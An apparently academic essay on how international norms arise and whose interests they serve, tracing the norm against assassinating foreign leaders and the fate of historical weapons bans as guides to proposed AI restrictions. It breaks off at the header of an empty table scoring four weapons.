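# Whose interests decide which AI restrictions become lasting international norms

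## What international norms are and how to tell whom they serve

An international norm is a shared standard of what states and other international actors should or should not do, whether or not it is written into law. Governments broadly accept that they should not permit slavery, use chemical weapons or murder one another's leaders, and a government that does so can expect others to condemn it. Some such prohibitions have lasted for centuries, while others collapsed within years. Political scientists have learned a good deal about how these norms arise, and their work is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed restrictions on weapons that choose their own targets, on AI in nuclear launch decisions, on certain civilian uses, and on who may have the most capable systems. It is unclear which of these restrictions will last and whose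 interests they would serve.

### Norms, treaties and taboos

Most scholars define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity," following Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks this into three parts: a sense that something ought to happen, a particular kind of actor, and a specific act expected of that actor. A community must share all three, and they must be specific enough for others to identify a violator. Jurkovich classes "sustainable development" as a moral principle instead, because nobody has settled who must do what. Much of the public language about AI is also too vague to be a norm. For example, "AI should benefit humanity" specifies no actor and no act, so nobody can violate it. "No state should let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon" could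 become a norm, because a violator would be easy to identify.

Norms are separate from treaties. A government can ratify a treaty for tactical reasons and believe none of it, and a norm can spread without a treaty, as votes for women did before 1930. Jurkovich gives the example of the United States, which has ratified the UN Convention against Torture. Yet in a 2016 Reuters poll, 63 percent of American respondents said torture was often or sometimes justified, and only 15 percent said it never was. The poll shows the absence of a norm among the American public but not what governments expect of one another, so anyone who claims that a norm exists has to specify among whom.

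Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how states justify their actions. When the United States kept landmines in South Korea, it explained at length why it had to, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines. Jurkovich objects that states also justify generosity. In April 2017, 41 donors pledged six billion dollars in aid for Syria and called this the responsible thing to do, but a state that gave nothing would probably have faced no consequences. Jurkovich therefore looks at how others react when someone breaks the supposed norm. The objection seems right about states that praise their own generosity but weaker about states that make excuses, since a government that makes excuses evidently expects blame. By either test, a signed pledge is poor evidence of a norm until someone breaks it and either makes excuses or is blamed.

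A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable rather than as an option to weigh. The standard example is the non-use of nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald describes how some American decision-makers once thought battlefield nuclear strikes in limited wars plausible, but such strikes later became "practically unthinkable policy options." The survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* challenges the term "taboo", finding that the American public mostly weighs the military usefulness of nuclear weapons.

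A norm is durable if it still shapes conduct, and breaking it still draws condemnation, after the circumstances that produced it have changed. Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* similarly holds that regimes, the sets of rules and procedures that govern an issue, must be more than temporary arrangements that shift whenever power or interests do. Age alone therefore doesn't prove that a norm is durable, because the interests behind an old norm may never have changed.

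### The life cycle model and its bias

The usual account of how norms grow is Finnemore and Sikkink's three-stage "life cycle". In the first stage, emergence, people, organisations, companies or states that campaign for a new norm ("norm entrepreneurs") try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, for example, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross, which promoted the rule that armies must spare medical staff and the wounded. In the second stage, the cascade, states adopt the norm quickly, often without any pressure at home. They want to look legitimate and to conform, and their leaders want others to think well of them. In the third stage, internalisation, professional training and habit make the norm so familiar that people stop debating it.

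A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have accepted it. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, to accept women's suffrage, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The landmine ban had the support of 60 states by May 1997 and about twice as many by that December. Some states' acceptance matters more than others', however. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and for landmines that meant producers such as France and Britain. For a technology that only a few countries can build at the highest level, nearly all the critical states would be powerful ones. Under the model, a norm that they oppose is then much less likely to cascade, although the landmine ban did spread after the United States refused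 to join.

Critics have complained since the late 1990s that this literature relied on unrepresentative cases. Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) summarises Ryder McKeown's argument that scholars showed a "nice norm bias" in assuming that an internalised norm, such as the one against torture, could not be reversed. Großklaus (2018), in *The Intertextuality of Global Norms*, thinks the bias is better described as liberal, since every norm looks nice to the people who promote it. On this account, researchers studied human rights norms that Western actors had successfully promoted, then presented their findings as an account of norms in general. Mende, Heller and Reichwein (2022), in *Transcending a Western Bias*, make a related criticism of the field.

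Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many new norms never reach the tipping point. But their norm entrepreneurs are mostly people like Dunant and the suffragettes, whose actions they explain by empathy, altruism and commitment to ideas. It is not obvious that this explanation also fits a government that wants to stop its rivals from acquiring something it already has, or a company that favours a rule its competitors would find harder to meet.

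### Interest, harm, and where interests come from

The interest explanation holds that norms arise and last because they serve powerful actors. Thomas (2000) argues in *Norms and Security* that great powers banned assassination because the ban strengthened their position against other states and non-state groups and made large-scale war and intervention look legitimate by comparison. *The global drug prohibition regime* similarly traces the prohibition of narcotics to decisions by a specific group of powerful states at the centre of the world economy.

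According to the harm explanation, norms arise and last because the forbidden conduct does serious damage. In its most developed version, which Finnemore and Sikkink report, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that norms spread well across cultures when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short. They say the same of norms about legal equality. This would explain why the nineteenth-century campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while an equally powerful temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, did not. Richard Price raised the main objection in his work on chemical weapons, which he considers no more terrible than other weapons even though they attracted a unique prohibition.

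Few scholars rely on either explanation alone. Ethan Nadelmann, who wrote one of the earliest studies of global bans, grants that international regimes tend to reflect the interests of their dominant members (quoted in To Prove Nothing, *Nadelman*, 2008). But *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) also gives a large independent role to moral and emotional motives, including religious belief, compassion, fear and prejudice. As fear and prejudice show, a moral motive need not track real harm.

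On a third view, interests may not exist before norms do. In Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996), Ronald Jepperson, Alexander Wendt and Katzenstein argue that shared ideas shape what states are and therefore what they want. They point out that Canada and Cuba are in roughly comparable material positions relative to the United States, yet one is an ally and the other a threat. Hardly any country today would vote to become a colony, though some once did. Dunant's campaign also worked this way, because the Red Cross had to convince generals that they could spare the wounded and still win. Realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, reply that such ideas merely reflect that distribution, and the same volume includes several cases of leaders using norms to their own advantage. But two of its contributors observe that this manipulation would be pointless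 if norms had no force.

If, as the third view holds, a norm can change what a powerful state wants, then any norm that survives long enough will appear to suit powerful states, and no case could disprove the interest explanation. An analyst therefore has to establish what those states wanted before the norm took hold, from what they said, built and spent at the time.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a rule that follows harm from one that follows power.

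- **Coverage.** Does the rule also cover conduct by the strong that does as much damage? The norm against assassination protects a head of state and leaves alone the war that kills thousands of conscripts. The drug treaties ban cocaine and cannabis but not alcohol or tobacco. A gap in coverage is suggestive only, because campaigners often ask for what they think they can get, and because some conduct is easier to police. Nadelmann concludes that a ban's success depends partly on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, which is a matter of neither harm nor interest.
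- **Exemption.** An exemption is a part of a rule that leaves certain actors or purposes outside the prohibition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. What matters is who asked for the exemption, and whether the exempt conduct is any less dangerous. Strong states can also seek one without touching the text, through contestation, meaning open dispute over whether a norm is valid or applies to a case. As *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* notes, actors promote the reading that suits them, but the expectations of others limit how far they can go.
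- **Cost.** Do strong states comply when compliance is expensive? Restraint from a state that had no use for the weapon anyway is worth nothing as evidence. Sanctions on apartheid South Africa are worth more, since, according to the academic website E-International Relations, they conflicted with the material interests of the states that imposed them. A single breach does not settle the matter, however. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, warn against reading a norm's strength off compliance.
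- **Equal treatment.** Do strong and weak violators meet the same response? Often they do not, as E-International Relations also remarks. Punishing a great power costs more than punishing a small one, so unequal penalties are to be expected even where everyone sincerely holds the norm. Unequal condemnation is more telling, because words are cheap.

### Which cases can decide

The table sorts prohibitions by how much harm the conduct does and by whether the rule helps or hurts powerful actors. Each cell gives one example and what to expect under each of the two explanations.

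| | Rule helps powerful actors | Rule hurts powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Piracy. Both explanations predict a norm. | Apartheid. The harm explanation predicts a norm; the interest explanation does not. |
| **Slight harm** | Assassination of foreign leaders. The interest explanation predicts a norm; the harm explanation does not. | Alcohol. Neither explanation predicts a norm. |

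Piracy killed sailors and robbed merchants, and the states with the most shipping had the most to gain from ending it. Both explanations therefore predict a norm against piracy, so its existence doesn't favor either one. The same is true of the failure of temperance, which threatened brewers and the governments that taxed them. Only apartheid and assassination can help us choose between the explanations, because the two predict different outcomes in those cases. The nuclear taboo is of limited help. Price and Tannenwald make a good case in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation cannot by itself explain why states have not used nuclear weapons. But Tannenwald's own view of the taboo's origins is that it "reflects both morality and self-interest," as quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Does the Taboo Against the Use of Nuclear Weapons Only Increase Their Allure?*

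Two of these placements are open to argument. Assassination does slight harm only in comparison with war, and the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 led to the First World War. Alcohol ruins many lives, but it is in the bottom row because campaigners could point to few innocent bystanders. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against drinking gained force once people learned that it harms unborn children. An analyst who already knows whether a ban succeeded can make either explanation fit by adjusting the harm rating, so the rating has to be made before looking at the outcome.

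### The norms nobody studies

Scholars also seldom study proposed norms that failed. Suppose campaigners launch 100 proposals, 80 against serious harms and 20 against slight ones, and one in ten succeeds in each group. The result is ten norms, eight of them against serious harms. A researcher who examines only those ten will conclude that serious harm makes a norm succeed, when it made no difference. The interest explanation can go wrong in the same way if powerful states sponsor most proposals, including most of those that fail.

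Temperance is a useful case because it is one of the few failed norms that the literature regularly discusses. Later work on declining norms has not fully solved this selection problem. Großklaus finds that it also chooses cases by their outcome, mostly norms that weakened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and so overlooks norms that were challenged and survived. AI restrictions partly avoid the problem because many of the rejected proposals are recent enough to have left drafts, votes and public statements. But AI restrictions are too recent to show much about whether norms last, so the only evidence on that comes from older prohibitions.

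## How the ban on assassinating foreign leaders arose

The norm against assassinating foreign leaders is one of the few that the interest explanation predicts and the harm explanation does not. For most of recorded history, no such norm existed. The *Arthashastra*, an Indian manual of statecraft from about the second century BCE, treats "clandestine war" as an ordinary branch of warfare. This usually meant assassinating the enemy, according to Articles of War's *State Practice in Assassination* (2024).

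### Rome, Venice and Utopia

Großklaus describes Rome as the only large premodern power whose military ethic condemned assassination as treacherous and dishonourable. In the best-known story, told by Cicero, a deserter offered to poison Pyrrhus, the Greek king who had invaded Italy, and the Romans sent the man back to Pyrrhus with the Senate's approval. Großklaus sees a strategic motive for this ethic, since Rome had the largest army of its time and lost little by condemning a method that mainly helped weaker trading and city states. The ethic didn't cover murders in Rome's domestic politics.

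The Pyrrhus story doesn't quite fit this explanation, because Pyrrhus had just beaten the Romans in two battles and Rome did not yet dominate the Mediterranean. But Cicero wrote more than two centuries later, when it did. Roman commanders also broke the rule when it suited them. In 139 BCE one bribed companions of Viriathus, the leader of the Lusitanian resistance in Iberia, to kill him in his sleep.

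In Renaissance Italy, governments hired killers and kept records of it. Großklaus reports that the official chronicles of Venice mention around 200 assassinations of foreign leaders between 1415 and 1525. Air Mail's *Day of the Assassins*, a review of Michael Burleigh's history of political murder, reports that the city's Council of Ten successfully commissioned about two a year. Both figures probably overstate the deaths, since Hans Morgenthau, the political scientist Großklaus cites, counted killings that Venice planned or attempted. In 1513 a Brother John of Ragusa sent the Council his prices for assassinations: 500 ducats for the Ottoman sultan, 150 for the king of Spain and 100 for the pope.

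It is less clear whether Venice was typical. Großklaus thinks assassination was common and widely accepted from antiquity through the Middle Ages. Time's *Assassination as Foreign Policy* treats the Italian cities as unusual, and holds that other European rulers seldom killed abroad, both out of a chivalric sense of fair play and because killing a rival monarch invited retaliation. If that is right, many rulers were already holding back before jurists called for restraint. According to a review of Villard's *Du bien commun au mal nécessaire*, which covers Italy from about 1470 to 1600, plots against princes there multiplied, and the princes retreated from public view behind bodyguards and spies, then began to employ hitmen themselves.

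Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) contains a defence of assassination. Großklaus calls the book a legal tract, but it is a work of fiction, and readers still disagree about how much of it More believed. When the Utopians go to war, they secretly put up notices in enemy territory promising a large reward to anyone who kills the enemy king. They consider this humane because killing a few guilty people spares many ordinary people on both sides who would otherwise die in battle. Großklaus points out that modern defenders of targeted killing make much the same argument.

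### From treachery to a written rule

In 1580 Philip II of Spain did roughly what the Utopians did when he declared William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt, an outlaw and offered 25,000 crowns for his death. Balthasar Gérard shot William in 1584. The killing did not spare ordinary people on either side from further war, since Spain and the Dutch did not make a final peace until 1648.

Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist who taught at Oxford, published his work on the law of war in the years after William's death, and Großklaus regards it as the turning point. Gentili argued that treacherous killing, which abuses the victim's trust, violates universal morality. He also warned that a ruler who has his enemies assassinated invites them to do the same to him. He treated how someone is killed as a separate question from who is killed, which later allowed jurists to protect rulers as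 representatives of their states. Gentili may look more important in hindsight than he was. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* describes Claire Vergerio's research on how later jurists cast him as the main architect of the modern laws of war, which she considers a myth.

States began to condemn assassination in the seventeenth century. According to Articles of War, they objected that it damaged trust between sovereigns, offended a warrior's honour and led to disorder. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius was more cynical about the related ban on poison. In 1625 he suggested that kings had probably introduced it, because arms protect a king better than they protect other people but are no help against poison.

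By the nineteenth century, governments regarded restraint from assassination as a mark of civilisation, much like restraint from torture. The first formal prohibition came in 1863, during the American Civil War, when the Union army issued General Order 100, known as the Lieber Code after the jurist Francis Lieber, who drafted it. Article 148 forbids proclaiming an enemy an outlaw whom any captor may kill without trial. It also describes rewards for assassination, such as those Philip II and the Utopians offered, as "relapses into barbarism." The order bound only the United States army, but it influenced later international rules. Fifteen European states adopted a ban on "murder by treachery" in the Brussels Declaration of 1874, which they never ratified. The Institute of International Law repeated the ban in its Oxford Manual of 1880, and the Hague Conventions then made it binding.

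None of these wartime rules singles out leaders. Article 148 covers private soldiers and citizens as well as kings, and the Hague rules forbid treachery but allow an army to openly shoot a king who commands the enemy's forces. Heads of state did have extra protection, but it was mostly unwritten. Articles of War notes that the norm against assassination was especially strong for them, even when they were lawful targets.

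Rulers did obtain a written privilege in extradition treaties. These treaties commonly let a state refuse to hand over someone whose crime was political, because liberals wanted to protect people who had rebelled against oppressive governments. Governments then added the attentat clause, which removed this protection from anyone who had tried to kill a head of state. A revolutionary who had shot at a king could therefore be sent home for trial, while one who had shot a policeman might live safely in exile, a difference that is hard to explain by the value of the lives involved.

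The norm also had an outer boundary, and the people inside it have always been best able to complain. Großklaus observes that J. M. Spaight's 1911 survey of land warfare recorded violations only by "civilised" states. In *Membership has its Privileges*, Keating (2022) draws a similar line today between an international society of states and the wider international system, and uses it to argue that fears for the norm are overstated.

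### The argument from great-power interests

Ward Thomas gave the best-known explanation of this history, first in the article *Norms and Security* (2000), which Trenta and Avramov (2026), in *Killing in the Name of the State*, call pathbreaking, and then in the book *The Ethics of Destruction* (2001). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Assassination needs little money and no army, so it is most useful to weak states and to groups without a state.
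2. Great powers have large armies. They do better when states settle their disputes in open battle than when anyone with a poisoner can reach their leaders.
3. In early modern Europe, the authority of the state was increasingly vested in individual monarchs. A monarch who condemned assassination was protecting the state and his own life at once.
4. Assassination also threatens disorder, which harms nearly everyone. Rulers could therefore condemn it on moral grounds that their subjects shared.
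5. If secret killing is murder, open killing by uniformed armies looks honourable by comparison. The norm thus makes large-scale war and intervention seem legitimate.
6. Because the norm supports the position of strong states, it does not depend on everyone else's compliance. It lasts, and in time officials stop seriously considering the option.

*Constructing Death* (Isacoff, 2002), a review of the book, explains the distinction behind the last step. Thomas separates "power-maintenance" norms, which reinforce the position of strong states, from weaker "convention-dependent" norms, which survive only while states keep observing them. The norm against bombing civilians from the air was convention-dependent, and it collapsed early in the Second World War once states had broken it.

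The book's case study of assassination opens with the Gulf War of 1990–91. President George H. W. Bush raised the possibility of killing Saddam Hussein and quickly rejected it, although many military experts thought his removal would help the war effort and American interests in the region. Bush also said that nobody would weep for Saddam. Thomas infers that the norm against assassination explains the decision, since neither strategy nor sympathy does. Isacoff reports that Thomas thinks moral principles and self-interest often support each other, and so does not treat norms as mere cover for whatever strong states want. Isacoff also reports that Thomas gives the fear of chaos as the norm's first source and the protection of monarchs as an additional one.

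I think the claim that assassination favours the weak needs the most defence, because the record is mixed. Venice, a rich trading city that faced much larger enemies, fits it well, but Philip II ruled the most powerful monarchy in Europe and used assassination against a rebel who could not match his armies. A great power has more money for killers and more spies to guide them. But it cannot make its own leader much harder to kill than a small state's leader, so it has more to lose from an exchange of assassinations than from an exchange of battles. The argument therefore works better as a claim about relative advantage than as a claim that only the weak assassinate.

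The evidence about motives is thinner. Isacoff complains that much of the early history rests on works of law and international relations that themselves rely on secondary histories, and that another researcher might have read the same past very differently. The book is also heavily Eurocentric and gives little reason to think that rulers in Asia, Africa or the Middle East adopted the norm at the same time or for the same reasons. A strong test of the interest explanation would need letters or council minutes in which seventeenth-century rulers discussed what they stood to gain. Grotius's remark about poison at least shows that an informed contemporary suspected kings of making rules for their own benefit.

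### Sovereignty, and the problem of Rome

Großklaus accepts that rejecting assassination suited Rome's interests, but asks why nobody else adopted the same position. Rome also had the dominant army and centuries to promote its view. Yet assassination remained normal practice for more than a thousand years after the western empire fell, so power and interest were evidently not enough to establish the norm.

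On this account, the missing element was a connection to a "meta-norm", a broader principle that holds narrower norms together and links them to the international order. Two such principles mattered. The first was sovereignty, each state's supreme authority over its own territory. Once jurists saw a king as the representative of a sovereign state rather than as a private enemy, killing him became an attack on the arrangement that protected every other king. The second was a body of liberal ideas about the individual, under which the manner of the killing was treacherous and barbaric. Großklaus argues that the norm was strong while it drew on both principles and weakened during the twentieth century as states came to treat assassination as a question of sovereignty alone.

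The Roman case helps to separate the two halves of this theory. Rome already condemned assassination as treacherous and dishonourable, which is very close to what Großklaus later counts as the theory's liberal side, but that idea did not spread by itself. If either principle made the difference in the seventeenth century, it was more likely sovereignty. The Lieber Code doesn't fit this reading well, since Großklaus finds no reference to sovereignty in its passage on assassination. Perhaps sovereignty was needed to spread the norm but not to write it down two centuries later, though this explanation may just be fitted to the evidence after the fact.

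Defenders of the interest explanation can answer the Roman objection too. A ruler benefits most from a norm against assassination when other rulers follow it. Rome's neighbours were weaker and, by the argument's logic, had strong reason not to give up the one weapon that could hurt Rome. Seventeenth-century Europe had several strong monarchies of comparable power, each with a king who could be killed and a successor who might be contested, so they shared an interest in restraint that Rome had shared with almost no other state. On this reading, a norm spreads when most powerful states want it, and what a single dominant state wants may matter little.

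These explanations overlap more than their proponents suggest. Sovereignty protected the same rulers who recognised it in one another, so it was hardly a neutral principle. Tying the norm to sovereignty may have been how kings turned a common interest into a rule. Timing cannot show which explanation is right, because sovereign states, large standing armies and the norm all developed in the same part of the world over the same two centuries. The Roman case does rule out the simplest form of the interest explanation, in which the strongest state decides and the others follow.

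### A leader's death and a war's deaths

Assassinating national leaders has a small direct toll. If the norm followed harm, assassination should do damage comparable to other conduct that states forbid. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) lists 298 reported attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Researchers often count a conflict as a war once it causes 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so one year of the smallest such war kills about seventeen times as many people as the number of leaders assassinated in those 130 years. The norm itself may have kept the number of assassinations down, but even ten times as many would total fewer deaths than that single year of war.

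The indirect effects matter more, but they are hard to measure because assassins tend to strike in troubled countries. If a country descends into violence after its leader's murder, it might have done so anyway. Jones and Olken address this problem by comparing attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Luck often decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. If chance decides who dies, the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar, and later differences between them are probably due to the death.

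They found that a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt, and the change tended to last. Killing the leader of a democracy had no comparable effect. The results on war are less certain. Assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was some sign that they ended large ones sooner.

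This gives More's Utopians limited support, at least where the victim is an autocrat. Only about one attempt in five succeeded. If that rate also holds for autocrats, a gain of 13 points per success is less than three points per attempt, before subtracting any repression that follows a failure. Most of the attackers were not agents of foreign states, and a country may react differently if it learns that a neighbour killed its president. The averages also exclude the assassination with the worst known consequences, that of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because he was heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne and not yet its ruler.

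Ease of enforcement explains some prohibitions, but it doesn't explain very well why states banned assassination rather than war. Assassins work in secret, governments deny sending them, and proof is often hard to find, whereas nobody can hide an invasion. A rule against war in 1650 may seem hopeless, but it would have been easier to police than a rule against assassination.

### Reprisal and disorder

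The better defence of the norm rests on what would happen if every state gave it up. Later writers have repeated Gentili's warning about reprisal. After the attacks of 11 September, Thomas (2001) argued in *Another tool against terror* that ending the American ban on assassination would eventually lead to reprisal. Carnegie Endowment (2010) recalls that Fidel Castro warned of dire consequences if anyone made another attempt on his life, and adds that democratic leaders are as poorly protected as ever. There is also recent evidence that assassination can lead to reprisal. Articles of War notes that after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, reports linked Iran to plots against Donald Trump and other American officials.

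But most of these examples describe a danger to leaders. They show why a president or a king would want the norm, which supports the interest explanation. Reprisals are an argument from harm only when they hurt other people, as they did in 1942. After Czech agents trained in Britain killed the SS general Reinhard Heydrich, German forces destroyed the village of Lidice and shot more than 170 of its men. British officials had been reluctant even before that. In 1939, when the military attaché in Berlin offered to have Hitler shot with a sniper rifle, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, refused to use "assassination as a substitute for diplomacy." Given what followed, that refusal probably did not save lives.

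The argument that assassination causes disorder was stronger in the seventeenth century than it is today. In a monarchy where authority rested in one person, a murder could leave a child on the throne or several armed claimants to it, and ordinary people would suffer in the struggle. Most modern states have a deputy leader and a procedure for succession. The argument is still strong where power is personal, but such states are often the kind of autocracy in which Jones and Olken found that democracy tended to follow a leader's death.

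The ban could be loosened to permit assassination only against leaders who commit genocide or launch wars of aggression, but EuroISME, a society for military ethics, points out that a norm "doesn't just get used by 'nice people.'" Waldron (2011) argues in *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?* that those who argue for a permission lose control of it once it becomes a legal norm. A government that wanted to kill an exiled critic would find a way to describe him as a threat. This risk seems to me the best reason for ordinary people to want the ban, and it has become less hypothetical now that political killings, which in Stephen Walt's account had become rare, are common again. It does not explain why the early modern rulers who established the norm protected their own lives but not those of the soldiers they sent to war.

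## Military usefulness and the fate of weapons bans

Rulers gave up little by accepting the norm against assassination, since few of them relied on assassins to win wars. Accepting a weapons ban can be a bigger sacrifice, because a government gives up something its army may need. Morton Royse, who studied the rules on aerial bombardment in the 1920s, concluded that a weapon will be "restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its ..." On this view, states ban the weapons they can do without, and the suffering a weapon causes matters much less.

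Nuclear weapons seem to confirm this. They do far more damage than poison gas, yet nearly every state has renounced gas, and no state with nuclear weapons has accepted a general ban on using them. A Hoover Institution essay applies the same idea to AI-enabled weapons, arguing that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

Royse's claim is a narrow version of the interest explanation because it covers what a state loses by giving up a weapon, but not what the state gains if its rivals have to give it up too.

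### Watts's six criteria

Effectiveness is also the first of six criteria that Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, drew from the history of weapons law. An effective weapon may reach enemies that other weapons cannot, as flamethrowers reach soldiers in bunkers, or it may win a war outright. States rarely give up such weapons. Wide deployment also works against a ban, because armies have already bought the weapon and planned around it, though they sometimes accept limits on its use. Disruptiveness, the power to upset an existing military or social order, works against a ban too. People at the top of that order often try to ban a disruptive weapon, but Watts finds that few if any have succeeded.

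Campaigners can create notoriety, meaning public disapproval, which makes a weapon easier to ban. Medical compatibility concerns whether field hospitals can treat the wounds a weapon causes. States readily banned weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, but they have rarely banned weapons that cause ordinary wounds. Novelty can help or hinder a ban, because soldiers tend to distrust a weapon unlike any they know, but governments may refuse to give one up before they learn what it can do.

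A weapon's disruptiveness matters most for understanding whose interests decide which bans last. If powerful actors got the prohibitions they wanted, disruptive weapons would be among the first to disappear.

### Crossbows and submarines

By the eleventh century, a crossbow bolt could pierce the best armour, and a commoner needed little training to shoot one. Church councils in 1097 and 1139 reportedly banned its use against Christians. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think the likely motive was to protect knights and princes from their social inferiors. They reject the idea that the objection was to killing from a distance, because ordinary bows had a longer range and nobody objected to them. But the decree of 1139, as they quote it, condemns archers along with crossbowmen, which weakens this argument. Watts also mentions, without settling the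 matter, a commentary that reads the decree as a ban on betting at archery tournaments, which would mean that a famous failure in arms control was not a weapons ban. Either way, crossbows were widely used by the end of the twelfth century, and nobles later gave them to one another as diplomatic gifts.

The historical record on submarines is much better. Under the law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine could hardly do this, because it was safe only while hidden and had no room for another ship's crew. Britain made compliance harder still in the First World War by arming its merchant ships and telling them to ram submarines that surfaced. Germany alternated between restraint and attack for two years, then in early 1917 declared that it would sink ships around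 Britain without warning.

Britain had the most to gain from a ban on submarines, which threatened the surface fleet on which its empire depended. It proposed one at Washington in 1921–22 and again at London in 1930. It also had a humanitarian argument and considerable public support. The American delegation at Washington received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints and 4,000 in favour of free use. But France objected at the first conference and Japan at the second, so the powers settled for restating the old rules on attacking merchant ships. The 1936 restatement gained the widest acceptance. When war came in 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to comply but began to relax the order within weeks. The United States, which had protested against submarine attacks on merchant ships in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

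A leading power wanted to prohibit the submarine but failed, because the states that stood to gain from the weapon would not give it up. As with Rome and assassination, one dominant state's interest was not enough. Poison was also disruptive, yet it was banned in ancient times. Watts suggests that it disrupted politics rather than battles, so rulers could condemn it without weakening their armies.

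### Poison gas and weapons of the weak

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Richard Price's history of the chemical weapons norm stresses that the ban was absolute. It protected soldiers as well as civilians, whereas a ban on using gas shells against civilians alone would have implied that soldiers were fair targets. Agreement was easy partly because hardly any army had such shells. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to join because, he argued, nobody could yet show that the shells were cruel.

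The 1899 declaration did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and their government argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, some 66 million of them by the end of the war. Price nevertheless credits the 1899 rule with some early restraint. Scharre and Lamberth give reason to doubt this, since France threw tear gas grenades in August 1914 and Germany fired thousands of shells filled with irritants that October. These attacks had little effect, so some of the apparent restraint was failed attempts to use gas, though the rule may still have delayed the use of lethal gas.

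Price also connects gas with the much older ban on poison, which Grotius suspected kings had created to protect themselves. Like poison, chemical weapons came to be seen as a "weapon of the weak", a crude choice for states that could not afford better. This supports the interest explanation because it suggests the stigma served those who could win by other means.

The record of who used gas does not fit its reputation as a "weapon of the weak" very well. Industrial powers used nearly all the gas in the First World War. Italy then used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and the Syrian government against its own people. The victims usually had no gas of their own and often no masks. The label therefore reflects whom governments feared more than who had used gas. That fear became more realistic in the 1980s, when Iraq and Iran used chemical weapons against each other, and a treaty banning possession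 followed in 1993. By then the leading powers had nuclear weapons and little need for gas. The timing is consistent with an explanation based on their interests, but the end of the Cold War also made inspections possible, and many states would not have signed without them.

### Rules that came before the weapon

States have sometimes restricted a weapon before anyone used it widely in battle. A government with no stockpile has less to give up, but campaigners have no victims to point to. Three such attempts had quite different outcomes.

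In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, meant for blowing up ammunition stores. A version from 1867 also exploded inside people. Russia offered to renounce it if others would, and 19 states banned it in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Britain secured a clause confining the ban to wars between the signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s a British arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded in the body instead of exploding. Critics said these violated the spirit of the 1868 declaration, and the delegates at The Hague banned them in 1899 partly for that reason. The British delegate argued that "civilised" soldiers stopped fighting when wounded but "savages" did not. Britain nonetheless accepted the ban by 1907, largely to protect its reputation.

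The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates expected more accurate airships. France and Germany had made progress in aviation by 1907 and did not ratify a renewal. Britain had refused the first ban but supported the second once it began to worry that aircraft would threaten its navy. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War, and states did not agree on detailed rules for bombing targets on land until 1977.

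Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the negotiations for the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. Other states rejected the proposal, partly because they feared it would restrict the lasers they used to find ranges and mark targets. Many governments also thought blinding weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross campaigned against the weapons by comparing them with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918, and early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two models. The United States dropped its opposition and cancelled its programme, and the CCW states banned the weapons that year. The ban covers lasers designed to blind permanently, so range-finders and temporary "dazzlers" remain legal.

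Defenders of early rules argue that even a failed one has value, because later negotiators can reuse its wording and principles. The bullet bans are good evidence for this, since the 1899 ban borrowed openly from the 1868 one. The evidence from bombing is weaker. The League of Nations invoked an unratified 1923 draft code when it condemned air raids in Spain and China in the 1930s, but the raids continued, and 78 years passed between the first ban on bombing and the 1977 rules. Hardly any rule can fail if it counts as useful whenever a better one eventually follows. The submarine rules are a counterexample, because negotiators restated much the same rules in 1922, 1930 and 1936, each time building on the last, and the major navies broke them anyway.

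### Scoring four weapons

Watts describes these weapons but does not score them. The entries below score each weapon on the six criteria at the date of a particular rule. "For" means the feature favours a lasting restriction, and "against" means it makes one less likely.

| Criterion | Crossbow, 1139 | Poison gas, 1925 | Submarine against merchant ships, 1936 | Blinding laser, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
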